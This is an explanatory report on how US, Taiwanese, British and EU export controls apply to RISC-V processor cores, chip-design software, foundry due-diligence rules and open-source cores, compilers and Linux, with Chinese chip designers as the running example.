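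This threshold is low for a modern processor. A core without a vector unit can reach it by performing one multiply-add per cycle at 2.5 GHz. The core in the example is nearly ten times as fast.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors* requires a licence for such items if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a military end use or military end user in a listed group of countries, including China. BIS can also notify an exporter that a particular customer poses too great a risk. It reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and the only licence exception available is for the US and cooperating governments.

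Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and government intelligence organisations, as well as anyone whose activities are intended to support military end uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* gives examples of such uses, including cruise missiles, targeting radar and military aircraft electronics. The rule covers both putting the processor into a weapon and using it to develop or produce one of these systems.

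BIS explained in its 2014 notice revising section 744.17, available on govinfo, that an exporter must satisfy every part of the EAR that applies to a transaction. A core under 3E002 already needs a licence for China, so a military buyer mainly changes how BIS will treat the application. For a core under 3E991, section 744.17 creates the licence requirement. The vendor then has to find out what its customer will do with the chips, which is difficult if the customer sells servers to anyone.

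### Chip design tools

Most EDA tools probably fall under 3D991, since it covers software specially designed for developing ordinary processors. BIS used the same ECCN in 2025, when it briefly required licences for EDA software bound for China. 3D001 is limited to software "specially designed" for the listed items, so a general-purpose layout tool should not fall under it merely because an engineer could use it to design an AI chip. A tool that its supplier built for one company's AI chips could fall under 3D001.

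BIS controls a few kinds of design software more tightly. 3D006 covers tools for chips with gate-all-around transistors, which leading foundries use in their newest processes. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The entry applies only to software specially designed to turn RTL into GDSII, a standard file format for layouts, or to optimise power or timing. The Wassenaar members agreed on the control in December 2021. BIS added the entry in August 2022, and it took effect that October.

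3D006 has little effect on a Chinese company designing for an older process. Suppliers can still sell it tools for earlier kinds of transistor, as long as the tools don't include software specially designed for gate-all-around chips. The control would affect the company if it wanted to move to the newest foundry processes.

Two entries from December 2024 may matter sooner. One of them, 3D992, includes software for combining several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, if the software both does floor planning and designs or simulates the die and package together. BIS requires a licence to send it to China. Many large server processors use several dies, so the entry could affect a Chinese company even if its individual cores and dies are ordinary.

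3D993 includes design software for multipatterning, which prints one layer of a chip in several steps. This lets a factory make finer features with older lithography machines. Chinese foundries depend on it because they cannot buy the most advanced machines. 3D993 refers exporters to a separate regional stability provision and to rules on particular customers and uses. Unlike 3D992, it does not name China as a destination.

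3E905 covers technology for developing or producing gate-all-around chips, but not the chip designs. A note restricts it to process technology used at a wafer factory, such as the recipe for a manufacturing step, and expressly excludes layout files, EDA tools and any other technology for producing a layout. 3E905 requires a licence worldwide, subject to an exception for some partner countries. Its number belongs to the new 900 series, which the Bureau of Industry and Security used in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) for controls it had harmonised with partner countries outside the older multilateral agreements.

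That exclusion applies only to 3E905. The layout of an AI chip can still fall under 3E001, and a layout containing a wide-vector core can fall under 3E002. BIS generally keeps process design kits, the packages of rules and libraries that a foundry gives its customers, out of both 3E001 and 3E905. A kit loses this exemption if it includes libraries for chips listed in entry 3A001. Other entries and the customer rules may still apply to these kits.

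3D907 covers software that works in the opposite direction, reconstructing a layout or circuit from electron-microscope images of a chip. BIS requires a licence for it worldwide, with the same kind of exception for partner countries. Someone who can buy a finished chip but cannot license its core might well want such a tool.

### Test suites and compilers

The public RISC-V test suites are not subject to the EAR because they are published. A commercial test package for processor designers most naturally falls under 3D991, as software specially designed for developing ordinary processors. A civilian company in China could then receive it without a licence, even if it used the tests on its own core that exceeded the limits in 3E002.

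The vendor has to be more careful with material supplied with the tests. A general test checks whether ADD gives the right answer, while a detailed verification plan for a particular core may explain how the core schedules instructions and which cases are difficult. If the core exceeds the limits in 3E002, parts of that plan, or an engineer's advice on fixing a failed test, could count as technology required for developing the core and need a licence. An emulator is hardware and needs its own classification.

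Compilers are further from the core's design. A compiler specially designed for use with an ordinary processor or computer could fall under 3D991 or 4D994, the software entry that goes with 4A994. A more general compiler could fall under EAR99. Some tools that prove large programs correct may instead fall under 4D993. BIS controls the three numbered entries only for anti-terrorism reasons and EAR99 for none, so which classification applies makes no difference to an ordinary Chinese customer. Encryption functions would need separate treatment.

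### What vendors disclose

Intel lists ECCNs for its products in a public database, according to its export compliance page. Wind River asks customers of its embedded software to request classifications by email, according to its *Export Compliance* page. SiFive, Andes and Arm do not appear to publish ECCNs for individual cores, so an outsider cannot check how they treat the limits in 3E002. A public list would be awkward to maintain because one core may come in several configurations with different vector units.

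SiFive classifies its products for export. In a job advertisement, SiFive (2023) sought someone to lead its export compliance work, including classification and licence applications to the US authorities. The company's public account of the rules is simpler. Che's report from a SiFive event in Beijing, *Amid intensifying tech war, 1 US chip design firm sees opportunity*, cites Jack Kang, SiFive's vice-president of business development, as saying that the company was free to export its commercial cores to mainland clients not on the Entity List.

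If Kang's statement was exact, none of the cores SiFive was offering in China fell under 3E002. That is possible if their vector units were narrow enough, or if SiFive counted each multiply-add as one result. He may also have been simplifying for an audience of potential customers. His statement is good evidence that SiFive considered most of its cores exportable, but it does not settle how a core like the one in the example is classified.

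Andes cores sent from Taiwan may fall outside the EAR, but Taiwan's control list largely follows the European Union's, which in turn follows the Wassenaar list. A wide-vector Andes core could therefore need a Taiwanese licence.

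## Legal text: rules on customers, design work and manufacturing

SiFive can send a core under 3E991 to a civilian company in Shanghai without a licence only if no rule on the customer, the use or the factory applies. Most of these rules are in part 744 of the EAR, and some apply even to EAR99 items. The main rule for foundries is in a note to 3A090, the entry for AI chips. For a Chinese company designing a server chip for a modern process, the foundry rule has probably mattered more since 19 November 2026 than any control on cores.

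### The Entity List and published code

BIS puts organisations on the Entity List when it judges that they act against US national security or foreign policy interests. For most Chinese entries, an exporter needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR if the listed company is the buyer, the end user or another party to the deal. An American company may still buy from a listed firm or belong to the same standards body.

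Suppose BIS lists a Chinese company that designs RISC-V server chips. SiFive then needs a licence to send it RTL, bug fixes or unpublished advice, even for a small microcontroller core. American EDA suppliers need a licence to supply it with their tools. Another Chinese company that already holds SiFive's RTL needs a licence to pass its copy to the listed company, because that is an in-country transfer of an item subject to the EAR.

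The listed company can still download XiangShan, the compiler GCC and the public test suites, because the Entity List applies only to items subject to the EAR and published code is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer could even post a correction to XiangShan's public repository knowing that the listed company would use it, but she would probably need a licence to email the company a private correction.

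An ordinary Entity List entry also does little to restrict a core that Andes designs in Taiwan without American content, because such a core is normally outside the EAR. BIS closes part of this gap by adding footnotes to some entries, and each footnote triggers a foreign direct product rule.

Footnote 1 covers Huawei and many of its affiliates. Footnote 4 covers companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) associates with supercomputers and AI chips. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the footnote 4 rule applied to 13 Chinese entities that BIS listed in October 2023 for their work on advanced computing chips. Under both footnotes, a foreign item can come under the EAR either as a direct product of certain American technology or software, or because of the equipment in the plant that made it.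 Such an item is covered if the supplier knows it will go into something the listed company makes, buys or orders, even if someone else buys the item.

These footnotes affect chips far more than cores. Advanced foundries depend on American equipment, so either footnote can stop TSMC from making even an ordinary processor for the company concerned. Whether the footnotes apply to Andes RTL depends on whether an American design tool "produced" the code, which is still unsettled.

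In December 2024 BIS assigned Footnote 5 to 16 organisations, citing their actual or potential support for advanced chip production in China. The footnote's direct product rule covers chip-making equipment but not cores. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to facilities that make advanced logic or memory chips, even if their owners are not on the list.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending the controls on listed companies to certain affiliates. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) calls it the 50% rule, after its ownership threshold. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a separately incorporated subsidiary does not automatically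 share its parent's listing, but a core vendor that sells to one still has to consider whether the RTL will end up with the parent.

### Military customers

Three sections of the EAR deal with military buyers in China, and they cover different items.

| Section | Items | Use or user |
|---|---|---|
| 744.17 | Microprocessors of at least 5 GFLOPS with 32-bit or wider arithmetic, and the related software and technology | Military |
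| 744.21 | A list of items that includes ordinary chips (3A991) and most EDA tools (3D991) | Military |
| 744.22 | Everything subject to the EAR | Military intelligence |

Section 744.17 matters most for cores because its speed threshold is low. Section 744.21 matters more to a company selling finished processors or design tools. Its definition of military end use includes items that support the maintenance or development of military equipment, as well as parts built into it. Section 744.22 has no technical threshold, so it would cover even the RTL of a slow microcontroller.

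All three sections depend on what the exporter knows or on a notice from BIS. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a vendor can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS publishes a list of military end users for section 744.21, but the list is not exhaustive. None of the sections covers published code, so a Chinese defence institute can build a processor from XiangShan's public RTL. The military rules would affect it only when it needed something unpublished, such as an American design tool.

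### Designing a chip and making one

If a Chinese company wants an American firm to adapt its core and prepare the layout, three sets of rules could apply to that work, but only one covers chip design in general.

The rules on exporting technology apply to design work because unpublished design advice counts as technology. BIS does not control the labour itself here, so an engineer in California can adapt a 3E991 core for an ordinary civilian company in Shanghai without a licence.

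Section 744.6 covers "US persons", which includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It can apply even when every item is foreign. Much of it concerns weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The part on semiconductors covers US persons who ship, transfer or service items, or help others to do so, for certain Chinese chip factories, mainly those that produce "advanced-node" chips. Advanced-node logic chips are those with non-planar transistors or made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below.

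An American who works in Beijing for a company with no factory therefore doesn't need a licence merely to design an advanced processor. Tape-out is riskier, because if she personally sends the layout to an advanced Chinese foundry, she is arguably transferring an item for use in production there, which the wording of section 744.6 could cover.

Section 744.23 applies to the items themselves, whether or not a US person is involved. It requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop or produce chips at an advanced-node factory in China. The rule again depends on the factory, but a licensed core can become part of what the factory uses. If SiFive knew that its customer would have a chip made on a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, BIS could argue that the RTL was for production at that factory and needed an export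 licence whatever the core's ECCN. BIS has not said how far back in the design process this reasoning extends.

In the one clear exception to the focus on factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a clause to section 744.23 on computer-aided design software and the related technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the customer will use them to design an advanced-node chip for production in China.

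This clause covers design, but whether it applies depends on where the chip will be made. If a Chinese company uses an American layout tool to design a 7-nanometre RISC-V processor that a Chinese foundry will make, the tool's supplier needs a licence. If TSMC will make the chip in Taiwan, the clause doesn't apply, and the supplier can normally provide a tool under 3D991 to a civilian customer without a licence.

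| Rule | Designing a chip | Making a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Export of technology | Covered; licence depends on ECCN, customer and use | Covered on the same basis |
| US persons (744.6) | Not covered for ordinary civilian work at a company without a factory; sending a layout to an advanced Chinese foundry is uncertain | Covered at advanced factories in China |
| Items for advanced chips (744.23) | Design software covered if an advanced chip will be made in China; cores uncertain | Covered at advanced factories in China |

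BIS's supercomputer rule, in section 744.23, covers finished chips and computers, including ordinary processors under 3A991, that an exporter knows are for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS sets the threshold at 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. The 64-core processor from the earlier example reaches about 3.1 teraflops, so a machine would need more than 32,000 of them to reach that threshold. A Chinese company selling servers in ordinary quantities is unlikely to fall under this rule.

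### How the foundry due diligence rule works

A foundry receives a layout and a customer's description of what the chip does. It can easily measure the die's size, but it can't readily tell how fast the chip will be, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's files. BIS found that Chinese companies were using intermediaries and shell companies to exploit these limits. In the best-known case, chips that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo were found in a Huawei product.

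The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that a foundry or packaging company can check, and it applies only to those companies. Other exporters of the same chip classify it by its actual performance.

BIS presumes that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a, the upper tier of the AI-chip entry, and is for data centres. The chip's speed does not matter at this stage, so the presumption covers phone processors as well as AI accelerators. It does not cover chips made on older planar processes, such as 28 nanometres.

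The foundry must then follow the licence rules for 3A090.a unless it can overcome the presumption. A customer's assurance is not enough. The rule, as BIS wrote it in 2025, gave three ways to overcome the presumption.

An approved or authorised designer can show that a chip is below the limits by supplying a datasheet or another statement of its processing performance and performance density. BIS approves designers individually. Its first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but not SiFive, Andes, Arm or any Chinese company. A company cannot be approved if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in group D:5, which contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

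Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in group A:1 or A:5. Designers that are located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have a parent there, cannot use it. The designer must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS each quarter. Designers originally had to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026 to remain authorised. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved this deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that has applied may count as authorised for 180 days.

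If the foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in most AI accelerators, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028.

An approved packaging company can make the same statement. BIS's first list had 24 such companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

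The transistor count is an estimate:

count = transistors per mm² that the process can fit × area of the die in mm²

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 200 mm² die then counts as 18 billion transistors, and a single die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 333 mm². This method may give a count well above the true number, because few chips use the maximum density throughout. In a close case, the foundry can estimate the number from the layout file instead. It must add up all the advanced logic dies in a package, so a processor split into four 100 mm² dies counts as 36 billion. An input-output die on an old planar process would not count.

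The rule's status was uncertain for a time. It originally worked with a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, which a correction in the Federal Register (2025) restated. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China argued in a letter to BIS that the announcement left it unclear whether TSMC still had to carry out the checks for unapproved designers outside China. There was less doubt about designers in China, because a separate licence requirement for AI chips already applied to them.

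### What BIS narrowed on 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) mainly covers data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and changes the presumption for foundries. According to the bureau's summary, the change leaves designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in destinations where advanced AI chips require a licence.

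The detail is in a Korean trade newspaper report. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that both packaging routes are now closed to a designer if it is located, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of these places:

- a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which together include China and Russia
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, to which the new rule also extends the licence requirement for advanced AI chips

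These designers can no longer rely on the transistor count and can use only the trusted-designer route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise describes the change as affecting designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where they are located or where their parent is headquartered.

The effect depends on where a company and its parent are based. A company in China cannot apply for approval and was never eligible for authorised status, so it now has no way to overcome the presumption. A Chinese company gains nothing by opening a design subsidiary in Taiwan, because the location of the parent's headquarters also counts. A Singaporean company without a Chinese parent can still apply for approval, and a Taiwanese or British designer without a Chinese parent keeps all the routes it had before.

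According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. The article says the change was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit. But the new rule also applies to Chinese companies whose ordinary processors were legitimately below the limit.

The rule took effect on publication, with a conditional 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the foundry provisions could still change.

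### A Chinese RISC-V processor at TSMC

In this version of the 64-core example, a civilian Chinese company designs the processor and TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process. The processor has a single 200 mm² die and no high-bandwidth memory. Its total processing performance of 197 is far below the AI-chip limits.

TSMC must first determine whether the chip is subject to the EAR. BIS's direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide, and a note for foundries states that the presumption applies under that rule too. TSMC must therefore treat the chip as an AI chip made with American equipment unless it can overcome the presumption.

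Until 18 November 2026, the die counted as 18 billion transistors, so TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan and attest that it was below the limit. The chip would then have had its ordinary classification, 3A991, and could have gone to the Chinese company without a licence if no customer or end-use rule applied.

Since the next day, the same statement has had no effect because the designer is in China. TSMC needs a licence to deliver the chips, even if everyone involved agrees that they are far below the AI limits. BIS could grant one, and the chip's low performance would be a good reason to, but the company can no longer count on routine delivery.

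The core makes no difference to any of this:

| Source of the core | Presumed to be an AI chip? | Can TSMC overcome the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| XiangShan's public RTL | Yes | No |
| A core licensed from SiFive | Yes | No |
| A core licensed from Andes | Yes | No |
| The Chinese company's own core | Yes | No |
| An Arm core | Yes | No |

The rule depends on who designed the chip, not who designed the core. A Chinese company therefore can't benefit from its core supplier's reputation. A Taiwanese company that builds a chip around XiangShan, a Chinese open core, can still qualify as an authorised designer because the choice of core doesn't change where the company is headquartered.

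An open core helps the company at the design stage because SiFive would need an export licence to supply its RTL, but the licence problem at TSMC remains. If the company is on the Entity List, a footnote to that list could prevent TSMC from making the chip even on a 28-nanometre process, which the foundry rule doesn't cover.

It is also unclear who counts as the designer when a Chinese company writes the RTL and pays a Taiwanese design-services firm to produce the layout and deal with TSMC. The January 2025 rule added definitions of five terms, but not of "designer". Treating the Taiwanese firm as the designer would make the restriction easy to avoid, so TSMC would take a considerable risk by accepting that firm's statement without asking BIS.

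### Taiwan, Britain and the European Union

Other governments' rules matter most for cores outside the EAR. Britain and the EU have, through the Wassenaar lists, the same 3E002 limits as the United States. Taiwan is not a Wassenaar member, but its list of strategic high-tech commodities follows the EU's.

Taiwan also keeps a list of organisations that its exporters, including Andes, need a permit to supply. In June 2025 it added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry.

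The listing gives Taiwan authority over some transfers that the United States may not reach. If Huawei wanted a modest Andes core written without American content, Taiwan wouldn't need to settle whether an American tool "produced" the RTL, because Andes would be exporting from Taiwan to a company on Taiwan's list. Taiwan's trade law mainly covers goods, so it is less clear how the listing applies when the core is below the technical limits and Andes sends only a file. A careful vendor would ask for a ruling before sending it.

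A British company needs a licence to send a 3E002 core to China, whether it exports the RTL on a disk or by email. The British government can also require a licence for unlisted items that may be for the Chinese armed forces, police or intelligence services. In the European Union, national authorities issue the licences, so Codasip would apply to the Czech government. EU law has its own rule on unlisted items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, but whether it applies to China is open to argument, because the EU embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, not the kind of formal decision the export regulation describes.

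Neither Britain nor the EU has an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rules. If Codasip sends an ordinary core to a Chinese company on the US Entity List, EU law doesn't require a licence merely because of the American listing. The transfer could still breach US law if the core has enough American content or if an Entity List footnote applies.

Published cores are outside these lists too. The Wassenaar, EU and British lists exclude technology and software "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright restrictions alone don't disqualify a core, so XiangShan qualifies even though its developers keep their copyright and attach licence conditions to the code.

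## Public code: what anyone can already download

Once published, RISC-V material falls outside American, British and EU export controls, but this helps a Chinese chip designer only if the material is useful. The licences and repositories show what a company may copy and which parts of a chip nobody has put online.

### The manual, the name and the ISO draft

RISC-V International publishes its *RISC-V Unprivileged ISA Specification* under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, according to the manual's preamble. Anyone may copy, translate, adapt or sell the text if they credit the source. The licence is irrevocable, so a change of terms would affect only later versions. It doesn't cover patents or trademarks, so a chip built from the manual could still face claims over either.

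Copies of RISC-V International's *RISC-V Instruction Set Manual* already exist in China. In 2024 the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had its source files on the institute's own server. These copies need updating because the manual keeps growing. The current edition dates from January 2026, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*.

The name "RISC-V" is less freely available than the text of the specification. RISC-V International's *Brand Guidelines* allow only member organisations to use it on commercial products, though researchers may use it for non-commercial work. RISC-V International also reserves the name for processors that comply with the specification, which allows custom instructions but not arbitrary changes. If RISC-V International expelled a Chinese company, the company would have to relabel its products. Some buyers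 might hesitate, but the processors would run the same software.

The RISC-V name is weak evidence of compatibility. RISC-V International used to have a separate "RISC-V Compatible" mark. Designs had to pass the public architecture tests to use it, according to the organisation's *“RISC-V-Compatible” Testing Details for ISA Profiles and Extensions*. RISC-V International has retired that mark and plans a certification programme.

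RISC-V International also wants the manual to become an ISO standard, which no instruction set has been before. Gallo (2025) announced in *RISC-V Takes First Step Toward International Standardization* that JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, would accept specifications from the organisation. The draft of the first volume was registered on 29 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's notice *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* (ISS, 2026). The German institute DIN took comments on both volumes, *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-1* and *ISO/IEC DIS 26791-2*, until 23 October. It sells the two drafts from €154.60 and €76.70, although the manual itself is free. China and the United States each have one vote on a draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

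ISO status would matter mostly for sales. Gallo cites Phil Wennblom, the chair of JTC 1, as saying that many countries base their national standards on international ones. Approval might also make it diplomatically awkward to treat RISC-V as a Chinese project. It would not change who can copy the manual. The draft does not cover the RVA23 profile or the server platform specification, which are separate documents.

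### Five open cores

| Core | Licence | Language | Class | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiangShan | Mulan PSL v2 | Chisel | Out-of-order, for servers | Institute of Computing Technology and Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip |
| XuanTie C910 | Apache 2.0 | Verilog | Out-of-order, mid-range | T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary |
| Rocket | BSD and Apache 2.0 | Chisel | In-order, small | CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project |
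| BOOM | BSD | Chisel | Out-of-order, for research | University of California, Berkeley |
| CVA6 | Solderpad | SystemVerilog | In-order, small but able to run Linux | OpenHW Group, an industry body |

All these licences are permissive, so a company can change the code, keep its changes secret, and sell the resulting chips without paying anyone. XiangShan's developers chose Mulan partly because it is not "contagious", meaning that it does not oblige users to publish their own work, and partly because its Chinese and English texts have equal legal force. Mulan and Apache both grant irrevocable copyright licences. They also license the contributors' patents, but a user who sues over patents in the code can lose the patent licence. Solderpad adapts Apache to hardware.

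The language a core is written in affects how easily a company can work with it. Commercial design tools directly read Verilog and SystemVerilog, the industry's usual hardware languages. Engineers have to convert Chisel, a newer language from Berkeley, to Verilog before they can use most tools. *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores* (Fu, Tedeschi et al., 2025) describes industrial EDA tools' limited support for Chisel as an obstacle to adopting BOOM and XiangShan. The conversion is automatic, but debugging is harder because an engineer who finds a problem in the generated Verilog has to trace it back to the Chisel.

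The five cores also differ greatly in size. CVA6 in its basic form decodes one instruction per cycle and has a six-stage pipeline, according to Fu and colleagues. The C910 decodes three and has twelve stages. XiangShan's Kunminghu generation decodes six and is the only one of these cores that its developers aim at data centres. XiangShan's 2024 slides list RVA23 as Kunminghu's target and offer the older Nanhu generation for industrial control.

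Alibaba has published four cores, the E902, E906, C906 and C910, according to AB Open's *Alibaba's T-Head Releases C906, C910 RISC-V Cores Under a Permissive Licence*. The C910 is the most powerful, but it uses draft version 0.7.1 of the vector extension, while its successor, the C920, supports the final version 1.0, according to Chips and Cheese's *Alibaba/T-HEAD's Xuantie C910*. The RVA23 profile requires the final version, so a company can't meet it with the public C910 without replacing the vector unit and adding hypervisor support. The public code on GitHub had last changed in June when Ecosyste.ms' *OpenXuantie* recorded the repository in October 2024.

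Fu and colleagues, who work in Switzerland, Italy and France, have since done some of the work. The C910's debug system and interrupts departed from the RISC-V standards, and its memory interface used a modified version of a common bus protocol. The researchers replaced or adapted these parts and committed to releasing the result. Chinese companies can use such improvements as freely as the original.

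XiangShan is much more active. A copy of XiangShan on GitCode, a Chinese hosting site, listed changes less than a day old when its page was archived on 3 July 2026. Developers had recently changed how the core predicts branches and prefetches data, and added version 0.4 of a new memory protection scheme. 贾丽 reports that telecoms and internet companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE, Alibaba and Tencent, are helping to develop the next version of Kunminghu.

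The July list also shows that XiangShan has borrowed heavily from abroad, though this matters little. Early versions connected their caches through TileLink, a protocol from Berkeley, and the team reworked American open code for the bus, the floating-point unit and the system cache. In about June 2026 the developers removed the TileLink version and settled on CHI, a protocol from Arm. Both specifications are public, so neither Berkeley nor Arm can take them back.

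### What the XiangShan repositories contain and lack

XiangShan's main repository contains the core's instruction fetching and branch prediction, execution units, memory access logic, and first-level caches. Linked repositories hold other essential parts, such as the larger caches, the interrupt controller, some arithmetic units, and DiffTest. Someone who copies only the main repository therefore has an incomplete processor.

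Another Chinese copy of XiangShan, hosted on GitLink, has short instructions. An engineer downloads the linked repositories with one command and generates the Verilog with another. A third command uses Verilator, a free program, to build a simulator that can run software. No step up to this point needs a commercial tool or anybody's permission.

XiangShan's developers promise to publish their "design, verification, and basic tool codes". That promise stops well before a finished chip. The missing parts include:

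- the memory interface, which consists of a controller that schedules requests and an analogue circuit that drives the signals to the memory chips
- high-speed connections for storage and networking, which have analogue circuits of their own
- standard cells, the foundry's library of ready-made gates
- SRAM blocks for the caches
- the layout

Public RTL describes SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, but does not include its physical design. The code defines a cache as an array with a set number of entries and bits per entry, which is enough for simulation. To make a chip, engineers replace each array with a dense memory block designed for one foundry's process. Open versions are scarce because, according to *Open-source Hardware* (2016), SRAM and input-output circuits depend closely on the foundry and the process, and the knowledge needed to build them is often proprietary.

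T-Head published slightly more for the C910. Its repository has the Verilog, a test bench and manuals, plus timing constraints and scripts for the layout stage. The constraints and scripts save an experienced team some work, but the team still has to supply the foundry's libraries and, in practice, commercial tools.

Every missing part has a public alternative if the designer accepts a very slow chip. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) built Basilisk, a Linux-capable chip based on CVA6, using only open designs and open design tools. The German research institute IHP made it on a 130-nanometre process and publishes the design rules and cell libraries for that process. Basilisk runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage, and its memory controller moves up to 124 megabytes per second. One channel of ordinary DDR5-4800 server memory moves 38.4 gigabytes per second, about 310 times as much, and SpacemiT's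 V100 has eight DDR5 channels.

Basilisk also lacked a fast connection to permanent storage. *Implementing and Optimizing an Open-Source SD-card Host Controller for RISC-V SoCs* (2026) describes a free controller that provides one. This is useful for a small single-board computer, but a data-centre processor needs PCI Express, which is far harder to design. The public parts that surround a core are therefore years behind the best public cores.

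Inspecting the code can't show whether it is good enough to use. T-Head publishes the C910 without a warranty, and the 305 GitHub forks that Ecosyste.ms counted measure interest rather than quality. Among the XiangShan changes from July 2026, one shortens a slow path in the circuit, and another replaces performance-test files that wrongly contained vector instructions. Both suggest careful work, but they don't show how fast the core would run or how many errors remain. The six Kunminghu cores in the V100 are better evidence because SpacemiT paid to manufacture them. However, SpacemiT had the XiangShan team as its partner, and a company working from the repository alone might not do as well.

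### Compilers and Linux

The main free software for RISC-V has been public for years. The compiler GCC has supported the architecture since 2017, and Linux has supported it since early 2018. LLVM, the other major free compiler, has officially supported it since 2019. GCC and Linux use versions of the GNU General Public License, which requires a company that distributes a modified version to offer the source code. LLVM has a permissive licence, so a chip maker can add support for its custom instructions and keep those changes private.

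A port to a new architecture needs continuing work. Developers have to tell the compiler which instructions each new core supports and, ideally, how long they take. Linux needs drivers for each chip's devices. A company can keep such changes to itself, but then has to fit them into every new version of the software. If the project accepts them "upstream", into the main version, other developers have to take account of them from then on. RISC-V International made upstreaming a priority in 2025 to avoid outdated RISC-V versions of Linux and other projects.

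American and Chinese engineers both do this work. Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Red Hat and Alibaba's T-Head were among the founders of RISE, a project that Linux Foundation Europe set up in 2023 to improve RISC-V software. RISE had spent close to €2 million on outside contracts by the end of 2025, according to RISC-V International. In 2025 it commissioned projects including automated Linux testing and work on the AI framework PyTorch and the language-model program llama.cpp. The sum is small for an entire software ecosystem, and engineers assigned by their employers do most of the work.

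Among Chinese contributors, engineers at RiVAI wrote much of the code that GCC uses to turn ordinary loops into RISC-V vector instructions. 贾丽 reports that SpacemiT is submitting its virtualisation and platform support for the V100 to upstream projects. LLVM's developers have accepted *Add processor definitions for XuanTie C910V2 and C920V2*, which covers newer versions of two Alibaba cores. Programmers can prepare software for XiangShan on an ordinary PC with QEMU, a free emulator. QEMU's *BOSC Xiangshan Kunminghu FPGA prototype platform* describes a virtual machine with up to 16 Kunminghu cores.

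Commercial suppliers sell assurance and support on top of this public code. Red Hat's *RHEL 10 RISC-V developer preview* (2026) is the third trial release of the company's business Linux for RISC-V boards, and it lacks the support a bank would expect for its servers. Compiler vendors sell safety certification. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, requires manufacturers to justify their confidence in their tools, because a compiler error could introduce a fault into correct code. The Swedish firm IAR offers a RISC-V compiler that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD has certified for such work. Customers get a frozen version, a safety manual and notice of known faults.

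A car-chip company that lost access to a certified compiler could still use GCC, but it would have to assemble the safety evidence itself, and its customers would have to accept that evidence. The loss would barely affect a maker of server processors, since cloud companies already run software compiled with GCC and LLVM.

### Keeping a copy and taking part

GCC, Linux and the open cores all use Git, a system in which every full copy of a project includes its history. If GitHub, which Microsoft owns, deleted XiangShan, anyone with a recent copy could continue the project from there under the same licence. Git does not copy the bug reports, reviewers' discussions and automated test services on the hosting site, and a government could cut off access to those. It could also stop developers from having their changes considered.

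On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, removed about a dozen people from the list of Linux maintainers, the engineers who review changes to particular parts of the system. Most had Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision a few days later and referred to sanctions against Russia.

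Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, summarised the legal advice the project had received. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies with which Americans may not do business. Under that advice, anyone working for a listed company, or for one that a listed company owned or controlled, could not remain a maintainer. Bottomley pointed out that much of Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States. He hoped that removing the affected maintainers would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project would not also have to remove existing code.

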